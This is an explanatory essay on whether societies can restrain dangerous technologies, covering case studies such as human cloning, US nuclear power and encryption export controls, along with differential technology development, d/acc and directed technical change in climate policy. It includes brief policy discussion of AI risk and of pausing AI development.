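Because of these biases, nobody can reliably estimate a success rate from a hand-picked list. Suppose societies tried to stop 100 technologies and succeeded with 50. Someone who starts from famous technologies might find 10 of the successes and 40 of the failures, and conclude that restraint works 20% of the time. Someone who looks for examples of restraint might find the reverse, and conclude that it works 80% of the time.

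A list can still refute the claim that restraint never happens, because one sound case is enough. If only one in ten of Maas's candidates passed the test, he would have 16. A list can also suggest causes to investigate. However, many of his cases concern a single country, and a technology that one country gives up may advance just as fast elsewhere.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, has a stricter criterion. It covers cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching earlier writing, so their set of cases has the same selection problem.

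### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many governments soon banned the cloning of people. Britain did so in 2001, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it. Nearly three decades after Dolly, no one has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

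The bans may have had little to do with this. Sandberg thinks they succeeded simply because very few people want to clone themselves. Most infertile couples can have children through IVF or donated eggs and sperm. Cloning has found a small market where it is legal and people want it. Argentine polo players ride cloned ponies, and some American pet owners pay tens of thousands of dollars to have a dog cloned.

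Doctors would also have had strong reasons to refuse to clone people. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported the first macaque monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They needed 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants from fetal cells. Cloning an adult requires adult cells, and when the scientists used those, 42 surrogates produced only two infants, both of which soon died. Without the bans, a few clinics would probably have tried cloning people, and some cloned children might now exist. But cloning would hardly have become common, so it is weak evidence that societies can refuse something they want.

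### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities ordered their last reactor of the twentieth century in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, show that the decline began before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which many people blame along with the safety rules that followed. About 40% of all cancellations came before 1979. Utilities had already deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine by the end of September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

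Slower growth in demand explains much of this. From about 1960 until the early 1970s, Americans' use of electricity grew by around 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After the oil shocks it grew by around 3% a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than 23 years. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but in 1975 they had 35% more, the kind of overbuilding that Collingridge described. Interest rates then rose to about 20% around 1980, a severe problem for companies that had to borrow for years before a plant earned anything.

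Regulation may still be to blame, because officials were tightening the rules well before the accident. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes 72% of the rise in costs between 1976 and the late 1980s to indirect costs, such as the pay of engineers and managers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites this finding and says most observers blame growing regulation. But engineers may work extra hours either because of a new safety rule or because their company began building before the design was finished. Koomey and Hultman note that work on many reactors started with as little as 10% of the design complete. MIT's news release about the 2020 study, *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, attributes only some of the excess cost to changes in safety rules.

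A restriction can also make a technology look like a commercial failure. Korzekwa argues that from about 1970 regulation and public opposition reduced the number of reactors, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaply. If each doubling of an industry's total output cuts costs by 20%, six doublings bring costs down to 26% of the original level, while three bring them down only to 51%. An industry that stops after three may then seem to have lost fairly to cheaper rivals. However, the MIT researchers found that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first, so American builders do not seem to have been learning to cut costs through experience.

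France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays, without an accident like Three Mile Island. In 1984 the US Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* that no electric utility would seriously consider a new reactor. With looser rules, American utilities would probably have finished more of the reactors they had ordered, but far fewer than they had once planned. Regulation therefore probably held nuclear power back to some extent, but nobody knows how much.

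### Encryption and industrial machinery

Barnett and colleagues cite two bans that failed. In both, a government tried to keep a technology from foreigners while its own citizens went on using it.

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. For decades the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it, though Americans could use it freely at home. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and people abroad soon had copies. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that would have let officials obtain the keys, but it found few buyers. The government took commercial encryption off the munitions list in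 1996 and removed most of the remaining limits in 2000.

Barnett and colleagues say that these efforts collapsed within five years, which is true of the Clipper Chip but not of the export rules. For much of the 1990s, American companies sold foreigners web browsers with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days with about 120 workstations. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 128-bit keys available to Americans were far beyond his reach. The rules left many ordinary users abroad with poor protection for several years, but they did not stop anyone determined to get stronger encryption, because software was easy to copy and send.

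*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for an AI treaty, credits the same rules with preventing wider private development of cryptography until 1996. That overstates their effect, since academics had published the main ideas behind PGP in the 1970s.

Britain's ban on exporting machinery lasted much longer. In the eighteenth century Parliament outlawed the emigration of skilled workers and the export of textile machines. It lifted the first ban in 1824 and the second in 1843. Barnett and colleagues mention smuggled designs, but emigrants also carried the knowledge in their heads. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in a Derbyshire cotton business, sailed to New York in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

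Richard Arkwright had patented his spinning frame in England about twenty years before that. The ban may have caused some of the delay, but American mills multiplied only after 1807, when trade restrictions began to keep out the British cloth that had undersold theirs. Until then, there might not have been many buyers for more machines. At most, the ban slowed an industry that was going to spread anyway.

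Neither government gave up the technology, so these bans provide little evidence about whether societies can. A country that keeps a valuable machine and denies it to others gives them a reason to copy it. If it also gives up the machine, its rivals have less to lose by doing the same.

### When bans tend to work

Sandberg draws some general conditions from a longer list of bans. They can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment or its use is obvious, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, or when there are many regulators, developers or customers. The four cases fit his conditions reasonably well:

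| Case | Large, visible equipment | Few people wanted it | One body in control | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No | Yes | No | No confirmed births |
| US nuclear power | Yes | Not until demand slowed | Largely, through federal licences | New orders stopped |
| Strong encryption | No | No | No | It spread abroad within a decade |
| Machinery exports | Yes, but workers could carry the knowledge | No | Only within Britain | Foreign industries grew within decades |

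Low demand should count differently from the other conditions, because a ban on something hardly anyone wants will appear to succeed even if it has no effect. Visible equipment and a single authority, by contrast, help officials stop people who do want the technology.

Governments can sometimes create a point of control. A 2006 US law stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, though it did not outlaw online gambling itself. Some people found ways around it, but Sandberg credits it with preventing the growth of a market aimed at Americans.

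He also finds that bans affect research and commerce more than they affect the technologies themselves, because scientists and companies usually work in the open and have funding and reputations to lose. Decades of drug prohibition have drastically reduced research into the drugs' possible benefits, while production and use remain widespread. A ban is therefore more likely to work against a danger that only a well-funded laboratory could create than against one that anyone with a recipe could create.

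No ban on Sandberg's list was completely effective. How much this matters depends on how the harm grows as more people use the technology. Korzekwa notes that someone worried about nuclear waste probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one. In that case, a ban that stops half of the stations prevents about half the harm. If one of Bostrom's "easy nukes" existed, a ban that stopped 99 out of 100 builders could still fail to prevent disaster. Sandberg expects that somebody will eventually develop cheap, deadly technologies even if the law forbids it.

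### Technologies with no good substitute

Barnett and colleagues instead argue that a society can hold back a technology that has good substitutes, as nuclear power does, or that would take many decades to bring a competitive advantage, as cloning would. But when a technology offers its adopters "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", they think any attempt to prevent its development will fail, although it may be possible to delay or regulate it.

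Drago objects that this is much narrower than Barnett and colleagues' claim that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the prerequisites exist. It is also more plausible. Encryption and textile machinery were very useful, had no good substitute, and spread. But they were also easy to copy, which on Sandberg's account is enough to explain why attempts to contain them failed. Recreational drugs are easy to make and give no country an advantage over its rivals, yet people widely evade bans on them too. To show that the size of the advantage is what matters, Barnett and colleagues need cases in which a technology is valuable but hard to build in secret. Their main example is nuclear weapons, and most of the countries that considered building them gave up the idea.

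During the covid pandemic, societies held back vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. The first covid challenge trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way. Korzekwa thinks challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier. AI Impacts estimates that going without them led to the loss of between 100,000 and a million lives and at least a trillion dollars.

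Challenge trials could have brought a large benefit quickly, but Korzekwa doubts that anyone was strongly tempted to run one, because a vaccine company could have kept little of that benefit. Barnett and colleagues could make the same argument, since their claim is about advantages to the adopter. A government that vaccinated its own people a month early would have kept much more, but no government arranged a challenge trial in time.

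Societies can also partly determine whether a technology has a substitute. Drago points out that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time. Governments and investors supported renewable energy while it was still uncompetitive, and it can now match fossil fuels on cost. Restricting coal therefore costs a country much less today than it would have in 1970.

Nuclear power illustrates Drago's complaint that the theory is unfalsifiable. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. Anyone who believed that forecast might well have called nuclear power too valuable to give up. In 2000 it supplied about a fifth. Barnett and colleagues now class it as easy to replace, and they may be right, but they made that judgement long after American utilities had stopped ordering reactors. They do predict that AI will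 inevitably automate nearly all jobs, but they give no date.

### What a delay is worth

Even a ban that eventually fails may be worth having. Suppose a technology carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year. Over the next 80 years, the total risk is about 33%. If a ban delays the technology by 30 years, people are exposed to it for only 50 of those years, and the total risk falls to about 22%. If they also use the delay to build defences that cut the annual risk to 0.1%, the total falls to about 5%.

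People also build defences against technologies they already use, so the ban accounts for only part of this reduction. If they built them just as quickly without the ban, the risk would be about 18%, and the ban would reduce it to 5%.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that even limited or temporary restraint on AI could make a significant difference, because safety research takes time. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He also worries that an international effort to restrain AI could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage, and that progress could build up during a pause and then reach a society that has not adapted to it.

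People lose the benefits of a technology while they wait. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) argues that the accident at Three Mile Island halted the growth of American nuclear power. It estimates that the country could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths and 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions if reactors had displaced fossil fuels. The estimate starts from a goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000. That goal was never realistic, because that many large reactors would have produced far more electricity than Americans used that year. But even a tenth of the estimate would be 230,000 deaths, while the accident itself killed nobody at the time.

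## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

A society can avoid the drawbacks of delaying a technology by speeding up protection against it instead. Sandberg's earliest example is the Mohists, a school of philosophers in China more than two thousand years ago. They urged rulers not to attack their neighbours, and also taught cities to withstand sieges, hoping to make attacks pointless.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. He called this "differential technological development". He doubted that states could fully enforce a ban, and a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology were a tiny machine that copied itself in the wild. He thought people had more influence over how fast technologies develop, and potentially over the order in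 which they arrive.

In biology, he wanted governments to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He thought research that helps attackers and defenders equally was neutral for security, though it might help against natural hazards. He made an exception for countries "we identify as responsible", and counted their lead over their enemies as a benefit. Most governments would put their own country on that list, so the exception could justify an arms race.

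### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

In 2022 Sandberg and four colleagues, led by Jonas Sandbrink, looked at how technologies affect each other rather than at each technology alone. They proposed changing when technologies arrive relative to one another, so that some reduce the risks from others. Solar panels, for example, reduce the risk from climate change because they can replace coal-fired power stations, and they prevent more emissions the earlier they arrive.

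They describe three kinds of helpful technology. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, as the code locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s did. Sandberg adds that the military resented the locks and may have set the codes to all zeros. A defensive technology reduces the danger without modifying its source. Sandberg's example is car safety equipment such as seat belts, but a vaccine is a clearer one because it protects people without changing the virus. A substitute technology provides the same benefit with less risk, as the replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals did.

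A substitute helps only with people who want the technology's benefit, since no terrorist would exchange a deadly virus for a harmless one. A coded lock likewise works only if the weapon's owner agrees to fit it. Against a determined attacker, defensive technology is usually the only one of the three that helps.

In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues say they considered calling the idea "responsible innovation sequencing". They also see merit in a definition of technology that includes methods and the design of institutions. In 2022 they proposed the idea as a principle, but by the end of 2023 Sandberg and his co-authors more modestly described it as one lens for generating policy options, which officials should then consider more broadly. The peer-reviewed version was renamed *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

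### Shortening the exposed period

Suppose a technology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year without protection and 0.1% with it. If the technology arrives now and protection never comes, the total risk over ten years is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

If protection comes after five years, the total is

1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.999⁵ ≈ 5.4%.

Most of that 5.4% comes from the five years without protection. The length of that period is

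years exposed = year protection arrives − year danger arrives,

so a society can shorten it by moving either date:

| Over the next ten years | Years without protection | Years with protection | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger now, protection never | 10 | 0 | 9.6% |
| Danger now, protection after five years | 5 | 5 | 5.4% |
| Protection two years sooner | 3 | 7 | 3.6% |
| Danger two years later | 3 | 5 | 3.5% |
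| Danger and protection both two years later | 5 | 3 | 5.2% |

Delaying the danger by two years reduces risk slightly more than speeding up the protection by two years, because there is no danger for two of the ten years. But people go without the dangerous technology's benefits for those two years, which could easily matter more than such a small difference in risk.

The choice matters much more if researchers can't develop the protection until they have seen the danger. Engineers learned a good deal about car safety from crashes, for instance. In such cases, postponing the danger also postpones the protection, and the total risk falls only from 5.4% to 5.2%. But hastening protection achieves nothing if nobody can make a protection that works, while a delay at least postpones the danger.

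### Whether protection is easier to hurry than danger is to slow

One funder can often get a protective project started, whereas delaying a dangerous technology requires everyone who could build it to cooperate. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of backing a good project, the chance that at least one does is 89%. If ten laboratories could each build a dangerous device, and each has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is only 35%. Sandberg also expects less political resistance to new funding than to restrictions, because scientists welcome the money.

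*Thinking Out Loud*, a post on safety technologies, quotes a related warning from the paper by Sandbrink and his co-authors that delaying a technology may be difficult unless a single developer, or a few who coordinate, lead the work on it.

Governments have hurried technologies before. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more, but Sandberg considers them poor models because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. He prefers the example of the long effort to make solar power competitive, during which the price of a panel fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped.

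Public alarm can also speed up the development of protective technologies. VoxEU's *Risk-mitigating technologies* describes research on CT scanners, which use X-rays to image the body. After the media covered accidents involving the scanners, manufacturers applied for more patents and introduced new products at a higher rate, even though neither liability law nor regulation had changed. This is encouraging, but patients had already been harmed, and patents are only an indirect measure of safety. When the first accident might be fatal, someone has to pay for protection before it happens.

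### Which technologies count as protective

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that the category of defensive technology is clear enough to guide funding. Some cases are easy, such as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft. But when he discussed harder cases with well-informed people, some told him a technology was obviously defensive, while others told him the same technology was obviously offensive.

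In the 1980s Ronald Reagan proposed a shield to protect the United States from long-range missiles, and many analysts thought it would make nuclear war more likely. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and whoever strikes first destroys 950 of the other's. A shield that stops 90% of incoming warheads would let through 100 in a full attack, but only 5 if the other side retaliated with its surviving 50. The shield's owner would therefore have more reason to strike first, and the other side would know it. An article published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues more generally that even a seemingly pure defence can escalate a conflict, because it reduces mutual vulnerability.

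A second-strike force, which can retaliate after a nuclear attack, has the opposite ambiguity. It can destroy cities, but its purpose is to stop anyone from using nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks the balance may depend on the owner's military doctrine and relations with other countries, and on how easily the owner could use the same missiles to strike first.

Nielsen also considers technologies unrelated to missiles. A brain-computer interface, which connects the brain directly to a machine, might help people keep up with advanced AI, but a company or government might use it to influence its users. Geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, might limit global warming, but it might also disrupt the Indian monsoon, as the climate scientist Alan Robock has warned. Bostrom advises against developing forms of geoengineering that would let one person drastically alter the climate. An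 attacker can also use a vaccine to immunise his own side before releasing a disease.

*Beyond Defensive Technology* raises one possible remedy, which is to design technologies that operate only when someone is actually using them for defence. This would not settle the hardest case, the missile shield, which already does nothing until missiles arrive. A shield is dangerous because of how its existence changes both governments' decisions.

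Sandbrink and his co-authors give a better, though partial, answer by asking whether a technology reduces a specific risk, given the other technologies around it. A small missile shield might then count as protective against an accidental launch and as dangerous in a superpower crisis. This makes the category clearer, but someone still has to weigh the two effects, and a government that considered only accidental launches would misjudge the shield.

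People close to a technology are not always good at predicting its effects. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. Sandberg recounts that in the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber.

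Sandberg thinks such judgements are more reliable when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. The risk in altering a pathogen to spread more easily, for example, is obvious. He is much less confident about general-purpose technologies such as the internet. Nielsen does not reject the idea either, but he wants people with different views to judge each line of work independently and at regular intervals. He also suggests studying which past technologies turned out unexpectedly well or badly.

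### Superintelligence as protection

In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He knew it would be dangerous but thought humanity would have to face the danger eventually. He argued that if superintelligence came early, it could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology, which would shorten the time between the first dangerous self-copying machines and adequate defences against them. Developing nanotechnology first, however, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

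AI could shorten the time people are exposed to a danger by speeding up both the danger and the protection against it. Suppose the danger would arrive in 10 years at the present pace and the protection in 15. If AI doubles the speed of both, they arrive after 5 and 7.5 years, and the exposed period shrinks from 5 years to 2.5. But Nielsen objects that AI might help attackers more than defenders. Institutions may also be slow to put a defence in place. If installing the protection takes the last two of the 15 years, and faster research does not shorten that step, the protection arrives after 8.5 years and people are exposed for 3.5.

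*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the danger superintelligence brings with the dangers it might remove. McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as nuclear war, which accumulate for as long as a society stays vulnerable, and step risks, such as the arrival of superintelligence, which come all at once with a transition. Delaying superintelligence therefore gives researchers longer to make it safe but adds to the chance of nuclear war.

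McAleese guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. If so, a year's delay reduces the total risk unless the other existential risks that a safe superintelligence would eliminate exceed about 1% a year. Natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes total only about 0.0001% a year, so the case for hurrying depends on human-made ones.

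The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates McAleese uses, gives engineered pandemics about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, or roughly 0.03% a year. An annual risk that low favours delay by a wide margin. But McAleese calls his own figures very uncertain, and if a year of research reduced risk by only 0.02 percentage points, delay would add more risk from pandemics alone than the research removed.

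By 2024 Nielsen suspected that few people still regarded work on superintelligence as protective. He wondered whether people call a technology protective when it addresses the danger getting the most attention, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and AI two decades later. Yet he had gradually come to think it plausible that AI would be essential for developing other protections, a prospect he found unsettling.

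Bostrom's 2002 list also included surveillance, because it would make regulations easier to enforce. Nielsen notes that many people see surveillance as a tool of tyranny, and he expects that by default it will increase risk.

### Spillovers and technological fixes

Defensive research can hasten the arrival of dangerous technologies, as the overlap between gene therapy and the design of deadly viruses suggests. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen argues that any sufficiently deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but it also underpinned nuclear weapons.

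A research programme with spillovers can still be worthwhile. If it brings the protection forward by three years, it shortens the exposed period by two years if it also brings the danger forward by one, but lengthens it by a year if it brings the danger forward by four. Funders therefore need to estimate both effects, and the effect on the danger is easy to neglect because nobody intends it.

Some protections require much less dangerous knowledge than others. Nielsen describes a proposal for wearable devices that would detect a biological threat and adjust the wearer's immune system in real time. Building them would require a detailed ability to control immunity, which an attacker might also want. Buildings can be made safer without that ability. Nielsen repeats an observation that high-containment laboratory space costs only a small multiple of San Francisco property, with both very roughly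 $1,000 a square foot. He thinks rich societies could afford to secure ordinary buildings if biological disasters became common or severe enough.

He also complains that the approach assumes "the cure for technology is more technology". Each new protection gives more influence to the people who understand and control it. In this respect, supporters of differential technology development resemble people who want technology to advance with almost no restrictions.

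Sandberg draws on earlier work to suggest that technology tends to solve social problems well when it acts directly on the cause, when people can agree on whether it has worked, and when researchers can improve an existing standard technique. Vaccination meets all three conditions, but a device meant to make rival governments trust each other would probably meet none. Sandberg says the Mohists' method of teaching siege defence is unlikely to abolish war. Bostrom's original recommendations also included peace, international cooperation and stronger democratic traditions.

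People may also respond to protection by taking more risks. If a vaccine made a kind of experiment 90% less dangerous but laboratories then ran five times as many, the annual danger would fall by only half.

### Defence without a central authority

Slowing a technology usually requires a powerful institution, and so do some ways of protecting people from it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an alternative called "d/acc" in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised and democratic. He chose the name in response to "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters want technology to advance quickly with few restrictions.

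Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, provided they do not put anyone in charge of everyone else. Clean indoor air protects people from a new virus without anyone tracking their movements, and encryption protects messages without a trusted official to guard them. Mass surveillance could count as protective under Bostrom's definition but would fail Buterin's test.

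Decentralised defence may not be enough against every danger. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested that if stronger liability rules did not make AI safe enough, the world should be able to reduce its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Some international body would have to control the reduction, so even his version of decentralised defence includes a central authority as a fallback.

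The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, has tried to make the idea more concrete. Its AI Pathways project published a d/acc scenario by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, with contributions from Buterin and others. In it, communities have local batteries and small solar grids that can disconnect from the main grid in an emergency, and local farms that supplement the ordinary food supply. The institute also commissioned forecasting questions about milestones in the scenario and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments on them.

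A reader of the announcement objected that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days' electricity, and that growing crops under artificial light is very inefficient. In the scenario, rich communities could afford robust backup systems while poorer ones stayed vulnerable, so decentralised protection might leave the poorest people most exposed.

In Britain a similar programme is called "def/acc". Its best-known advocate, the technology investor Matt Clifford, interprets the term very broadly, as building infrastructure for a future in which "our values win". Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, finds this too vague to guide government funding. He would first choose the fields that matter most strategically and identify technologies in them that favour defence. He would then develop some of these sooner or further than rival technologies,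 and plan in advance how to get them to defenders. This last step matters because a protection that remains in a laboratory does not shorten the exposed period. Moulange has applied the method to chemical and biological defence.

These projects are mostly plans, and neither a scenario nor a prize for comments can show that the approach reduces risk. Encryption provides better evidence, although the engineers working on it rarely use either name. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that now protect most internet traffic. Engineers are trying to replace those methods before anyone builds such a machine, and Sandberg calls this effort a clear example of differential technology development. The US standards agency NIST opened a public competition for new methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in 2024. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which handles a large share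 of the world's web traffic, reported that more than half of the human traffic it carried used encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

This case was unusually favourable because engineers knew what the attack would be years in advance, could replace the vulnerable part directly, and could reach millions of people through browser updates. Even so, the new methods cannot protect messages already recorded and stored until a quantum computer can read them. To keep a message secret for twenty years, its sender needs the new encryption up to twenty years before such a computer exists.

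## Managing markets

Cloudflare had a commercial reason to replace its encryption, because its customers pay it to protect their traffic. A company that makes DNA to order has much less reason to check whether a customer is assembling a deadly virus. Suppose a pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage, and checks costing $1 million a year lower the annual chance of one by one in a million. The checks then prevent an expected $10 million of damage a year. But the company would bear hardly any of that damage, its honest customers get only a slower and more expensive service, and a rival that skips the checks can charge less.

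The missing $10 million is an externality, and externalities are the main reason markets supply too little safety. Buyers who bear the danger themselves may also be unable to tell a safe product from a dangerous one, so they won't pay more for the safe one. Some protections benefit everyone, whether or not they pay. For example, *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) concludes that without government action, private researchers would not work at all on inventions that would help the planet recover from pollution.

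A government can order DNA companies to check their customers, but to get a precaution that nobody has invented yet, it has to change which inventions are profitable. Directed technical change is the economic theory of how prices, market size and policy determine which kinds of invention people pursue.

### Why research stays dirty

Acemoglu and colleagues model an economy that makes everything from a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar power and coal power. Each scientist chooses which input's machines to improve. Success makes a machine better by a fixed percentage and gives its inventor a temporary monopoly. If success is equally likely in both fields, the profit from clean research, divided by the profit from dirty research, is

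price effect × market-size effect × productivity effect.

The price effect favours improvements to whichever input is scarcer and so more expensive. The market-size effect favours machines that more workers use. The productivity effect favours the more advanced field, because inventors build on earlier inventions and a 10% improvement adds more to a good machine than to a poor one.

Suppose clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones, so the productivity effect is 1/2. Clean power is then more expensive, and in this model the resulting price effect of 2 cancels the productivity effect. The balance therefore depends on market size, which in turn depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty power. If the elasticity is 4, a 1% rise in the relative price of dirty power raises the use of clean power relative to dirty power by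 4%. With that elasticity, and with machines accounting for a third of the value of each input, the clean sector has a quarter as many workers as the dirty one. Multiplying the price, market size and productivity effects gives 2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4, so dirty research is four times as profitable as clean research.

Every scientist therefore works on dirty machines, which widens the productivity gap between dirty and clean ones. If each round of research raises productivity by 10%, dirty machines are 3.2 times as productive as clean ones after five rounds, and dirty research pays about ten times as well. Without a policy, this continues in the model until pollution does irreversible damage.

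A shortage of fuel could prevent this. If dirty power depends on a fuel that is running out, the fuel's rising cost eventually makes clean research more profitable without government help. That may happen with oil, but Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that coal will become scarce soon enough.

### When a temporary policy is enough

A government can break the pattern by subsidising clean research. In the example, the subsidy must at first more than quadruple the profit from that research. Clean machines then improve by 10% a round while dirty ones stay the same, and after eight rounds the clean ones are ahead. Market size now favours clean research, so scientists continue with it after the subsidy ends.

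Delay makes the policy more expensive. If the government waits five rounds, it has to start with a subsidy that multiplies profits more than tenfold, and it needs 13 rounds instead of eight. The economy also grows slowly during the catch-up, because scientists are improving machines that few people use yet.

Whether a temporary subsidy is enough depends on the elasticity of substitution. Better clean machines draw workers away from the dirty sector, but they also make the economy richer, and a richer economy wants more of both inputs. If buyers switch easily, dirty production falls. If they do not, it keeps growing even though nobody is improving dirty machines any more. These are the results when machines account for a third of the value of each input and clean technology is already far ahead:

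| Elasticity of substitution | Dirty production when clean productivity doubles | What prevents disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Falls by about 69% | A temporary subsidy, if the environment starts in good condition |
| 1.25 | Rises by about 12% | Permanent intervention |
| 0.5 | Has to grow if the economy is to grow | An end to growth |

Acemoglu and colleagues think energy belongs in the top row, because solar power that people can store and transport can replace power from coal. They recommend a carbon tax to reduce present emissions and a subsidy to redirect research. A tax alone could do both, but it would usually have to be higher and would reduce production more than necessary.

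In earlier climate models, new technology arrived on its own. According to *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022), the best policy in those models was a carbon tax that kept rising. The newer theory is more hopeful, partly because its model is simplified so that the environment recovers fairly quickly once dirty production falls. Carbon dioxide stays in the air much longer than that, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that a real carbon tax would have to last longer too.

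In an extension of the model with a rich North and a poorer South, Acemoglu and colleagues find that regulation in the North alone may be enough to avoid a global disaster if buyers switch easily from dirty goods to clean ones. Once clean technology is cheaper, firms in the South have their own reasons to adopt it. The common objection that a tax in one country drives dirty factories to another is much stronger where switching is difficult.

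### What inventors did when energy prices rose

The oil shocks of the 1970s provided a test of whether prices redirect invention. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices led to more energy patents. He compared prices with the share of all patents that went to fields such as solar power, heat pumps and the recovery of industrial waste heat. Using shares removed the effect of changes in the overall rate of patenting.

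In Popp's 1999 draft, a 10% rise in energy prices raises the share of energy patents by about 6%, with most of the increase coming in the following year. In the published paper, the long-run increase is smaller, about 3.5%. Even using the draft's estimate, doubling energy prices would raise the share by only about 50%.

The response also faded: patents in most of the fields peaked in the late 1970s, although prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns. He measured how often later patents cited earlier ones and found that in most fields newer patents were less useful to later inventors. This fits poorly with the model, in which each clean invention makes the next one more valuable. If successive inventions become harder to find, a government may have to subsidise clean research for longer than the model implies.

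Higher energy prices also differ from a carbon tax because they can encourage dirty technologies as well as clean ones. The technologies Popp studied included turning coal into liquid fuel and gas, which high oil prices encouraged along with solar power. His results are good evidence that inventors respond to prices, but weaker evidence that they turn to cleaner technology.

The car industry provides better evidence on direction. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared firms' patents for combustion engines ("dirty") with their patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars ("clean") across 80 countries. Firms that faced 10% higher fuel prices, including tax, filed roughly 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones.

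Aghion and colleagues also found that firms tended to stick with the kind of technology they had worked on before, as the theory predicts. A fuel tax therefore has to overcome a carmaker's experience with combustion engines as well as its customers' habits. However, the study counted patents rather than sales, and carmakers sold very few electric cars during the years when they filed these patents.

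### How solar panels became cheap

In 2000 a German law required grid companies to buy solar electricity for twenty years at about 51 euro cents a kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households then paid for power. Other countries passed similar laws, and manufacturers built larger factories to meet the demand. In 2019 dollars, solar panels cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019. The price fell by more than 90% in the two decades after 2000.

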